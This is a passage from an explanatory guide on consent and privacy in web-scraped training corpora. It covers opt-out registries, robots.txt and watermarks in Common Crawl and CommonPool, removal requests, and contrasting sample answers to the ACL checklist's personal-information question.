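If a corpus keeps the web address of each page, its builder can delete pages on request and apply other people's deletion lists without waiting for Common Crawl. But the addresses also help strangers find the original pages, so the builder might keep them in a private file and use them only for removals.

### How owners say no

Owners can also object in advance through robots.txt or an opt-out registry. Common Crawl (2025) publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, because many people who use its archive don't know about these requests. One entry covers more than 900 news sites. In a submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl argued that model developers, not the archive, should apply such opt-outs. This would work if every developer checked the registry, but a corpus builder who wants to be sure the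 opt-outs are applied should do so before release.

Many objections never appear in a registry. In November 2025, Lee and colleagues looked for them in CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion image links, and estimated that about 122 million of its English-language samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the data stored with the image file. In the small version of the collection they found 123,096 such samples, of which at most 747 had a notice in more than one of these places. Checking only the captions would have found fewer than one in ten of these samples.

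A copyright notice or watermark doesn't necessarily mean that the owner objects to training, but either is a reason to ask. Watermarks are hard to detect. Lee and colleagues saw one on 106 of 955 random images. The best of their four detectors, judged by precision and recall together, found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

Robots.txt is easier for software to read, but the way people download CommonPool largely bypasses it. A site can bar particular crawlers by name. Lee and colleagues checked the sites that supply the most images and found many that name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Of the samples from those sites, 89% were on sites that now bar it completely. Since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, they suspect that the owners added the rule after it had copied their pages. CommonPool's users still download images from those sites,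 and the rule doesn't apply to their download program because it doesn't identify itself as CCBot or any other AI crawler. A rule covering every crawler would apply, but few sites bar all crawlers completely, presumably because that would also keep out search engines.

Releasing only links can also make it hard for users to tell what a website allows. CommonPool gives the address of the image file but not of the page where the picture appeared. Nearly half of the samples from the 50 largest sources are on servers that store files for other websites, so users can learn little about a website's rules from the server's terms. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the page address too. They also want curators to warn users that they are the ones scraping the images and are responsible for following each site's rules. Otherwise users may assume that the curators have already dealt with consent.

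A single standard would help with the scattered signals. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions work on one, called AIPREF, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. But the people who control a website would presumably set its preferences, as they do with robots.txt, so someone who posts on a forum or is named in a review would still have no say.

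### People who never ask, and copies that nobody can reach

Lee and colleagues prefer that people opt in, because many have no idea that anyone scrapes their work or trains models on it. Every removal form has the same problem. A man whose landlord named him in a review is unlikely to know that the review is in a corpus, or which of dozens of builders to write to. Builders can make requests easier by searching for an email address or phrase that someone sends them. But they can't expect requests to catch more than a small fraction of what people would want removed, so a removal form can't replace filtering.

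When a request arrives, the builder has to tell people who already have the corpus. This takes one email if users are registered, but with an open download the builder can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Mirrors run by others may carry the old version for years. A public list of the deleted documents would help honest users delete them too, but it would also show everyone else where to find the deleted material. The same problem arose with the list of social security numbers from an audit of RVL-CDIP.

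Deleting information from a corpus does not change models already trained on it. The developer can block certain answers or train the next model on the corrected version. Retraining a large model to remove one person's phone number would cost far too much, and people may already have downloaded the weights of an open model. The only dependable time to remove information that could do serious harm, such as a home address or bank account number, is before release.

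### Two answers to the checklist

The ACL checklist asks authors how they checked for personal information and offensive content, and what they did to protect people. Imagine a corpus of 40 million forum posts and customer reviews. Its builders could write:

> Yes. The corpus contains only publicly available posts and reviews. We applied industry-standard filters to remove sensitive content. Users are responsible for complying with applicable laws.

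Or they could write:

> Yes. We left out 14 forums for children or for people with particular illnesses. In the remaining 40 million documents, we used regular expressions to mask email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which changed 1.2 million documents. We checked 500 masked items, and 455 were real addresses or phone numbers. Two of us then read 2,000 random documents from the finished corpus. Six still contained an email address or phone number, 212 named a private person, 18 described an identifiable person's health, and 58 were abusive. We kept names because the detector we tried also removed the names of authors and actors from reviews. We kept abusive documents because moderation researchers need them, and we give every document a toxicity score. We know of no affordable filter that finds health details in ordinary prose, so we give the text only to registered researchers,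 who agree to delete whatever we withdraw. People can request removal by sending a phrase from the post to privacy@example.org, and we reply within 14 days.

The first answer would fit almost any dataset. It names no filter and gives no counts, so a reviewer can't tell how many phone numbers, if any, the builders masked. "Publicly available" describes where the text came from, which doesn't answer the checklist question.

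The second answer is adequate because a reader can check it and disagree with it. It lists the filters and shows that about one in eleven masked items was harmless. It also measures what the filters left behind, which was 18 documents in a sample of 2,000. That is 0.9%, or about 360,000 documents in the whole corpus, though with a sample of this size the true figure could be roughly 210,000 to 570,000. The builders give a separate reason for leaving in each kind of material, and they restrict access because of the kind they couldn't filter. People who find themselves in the corpus know where to write and what to send.

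The builders can give an adequate answer and still have made a bad decision. For example, a reviewer might reasonably think that 360,000 documents about identifiable people's health are too many to share, even with registered researchers, and ask the builders to drop more forums before sharing the corpus.
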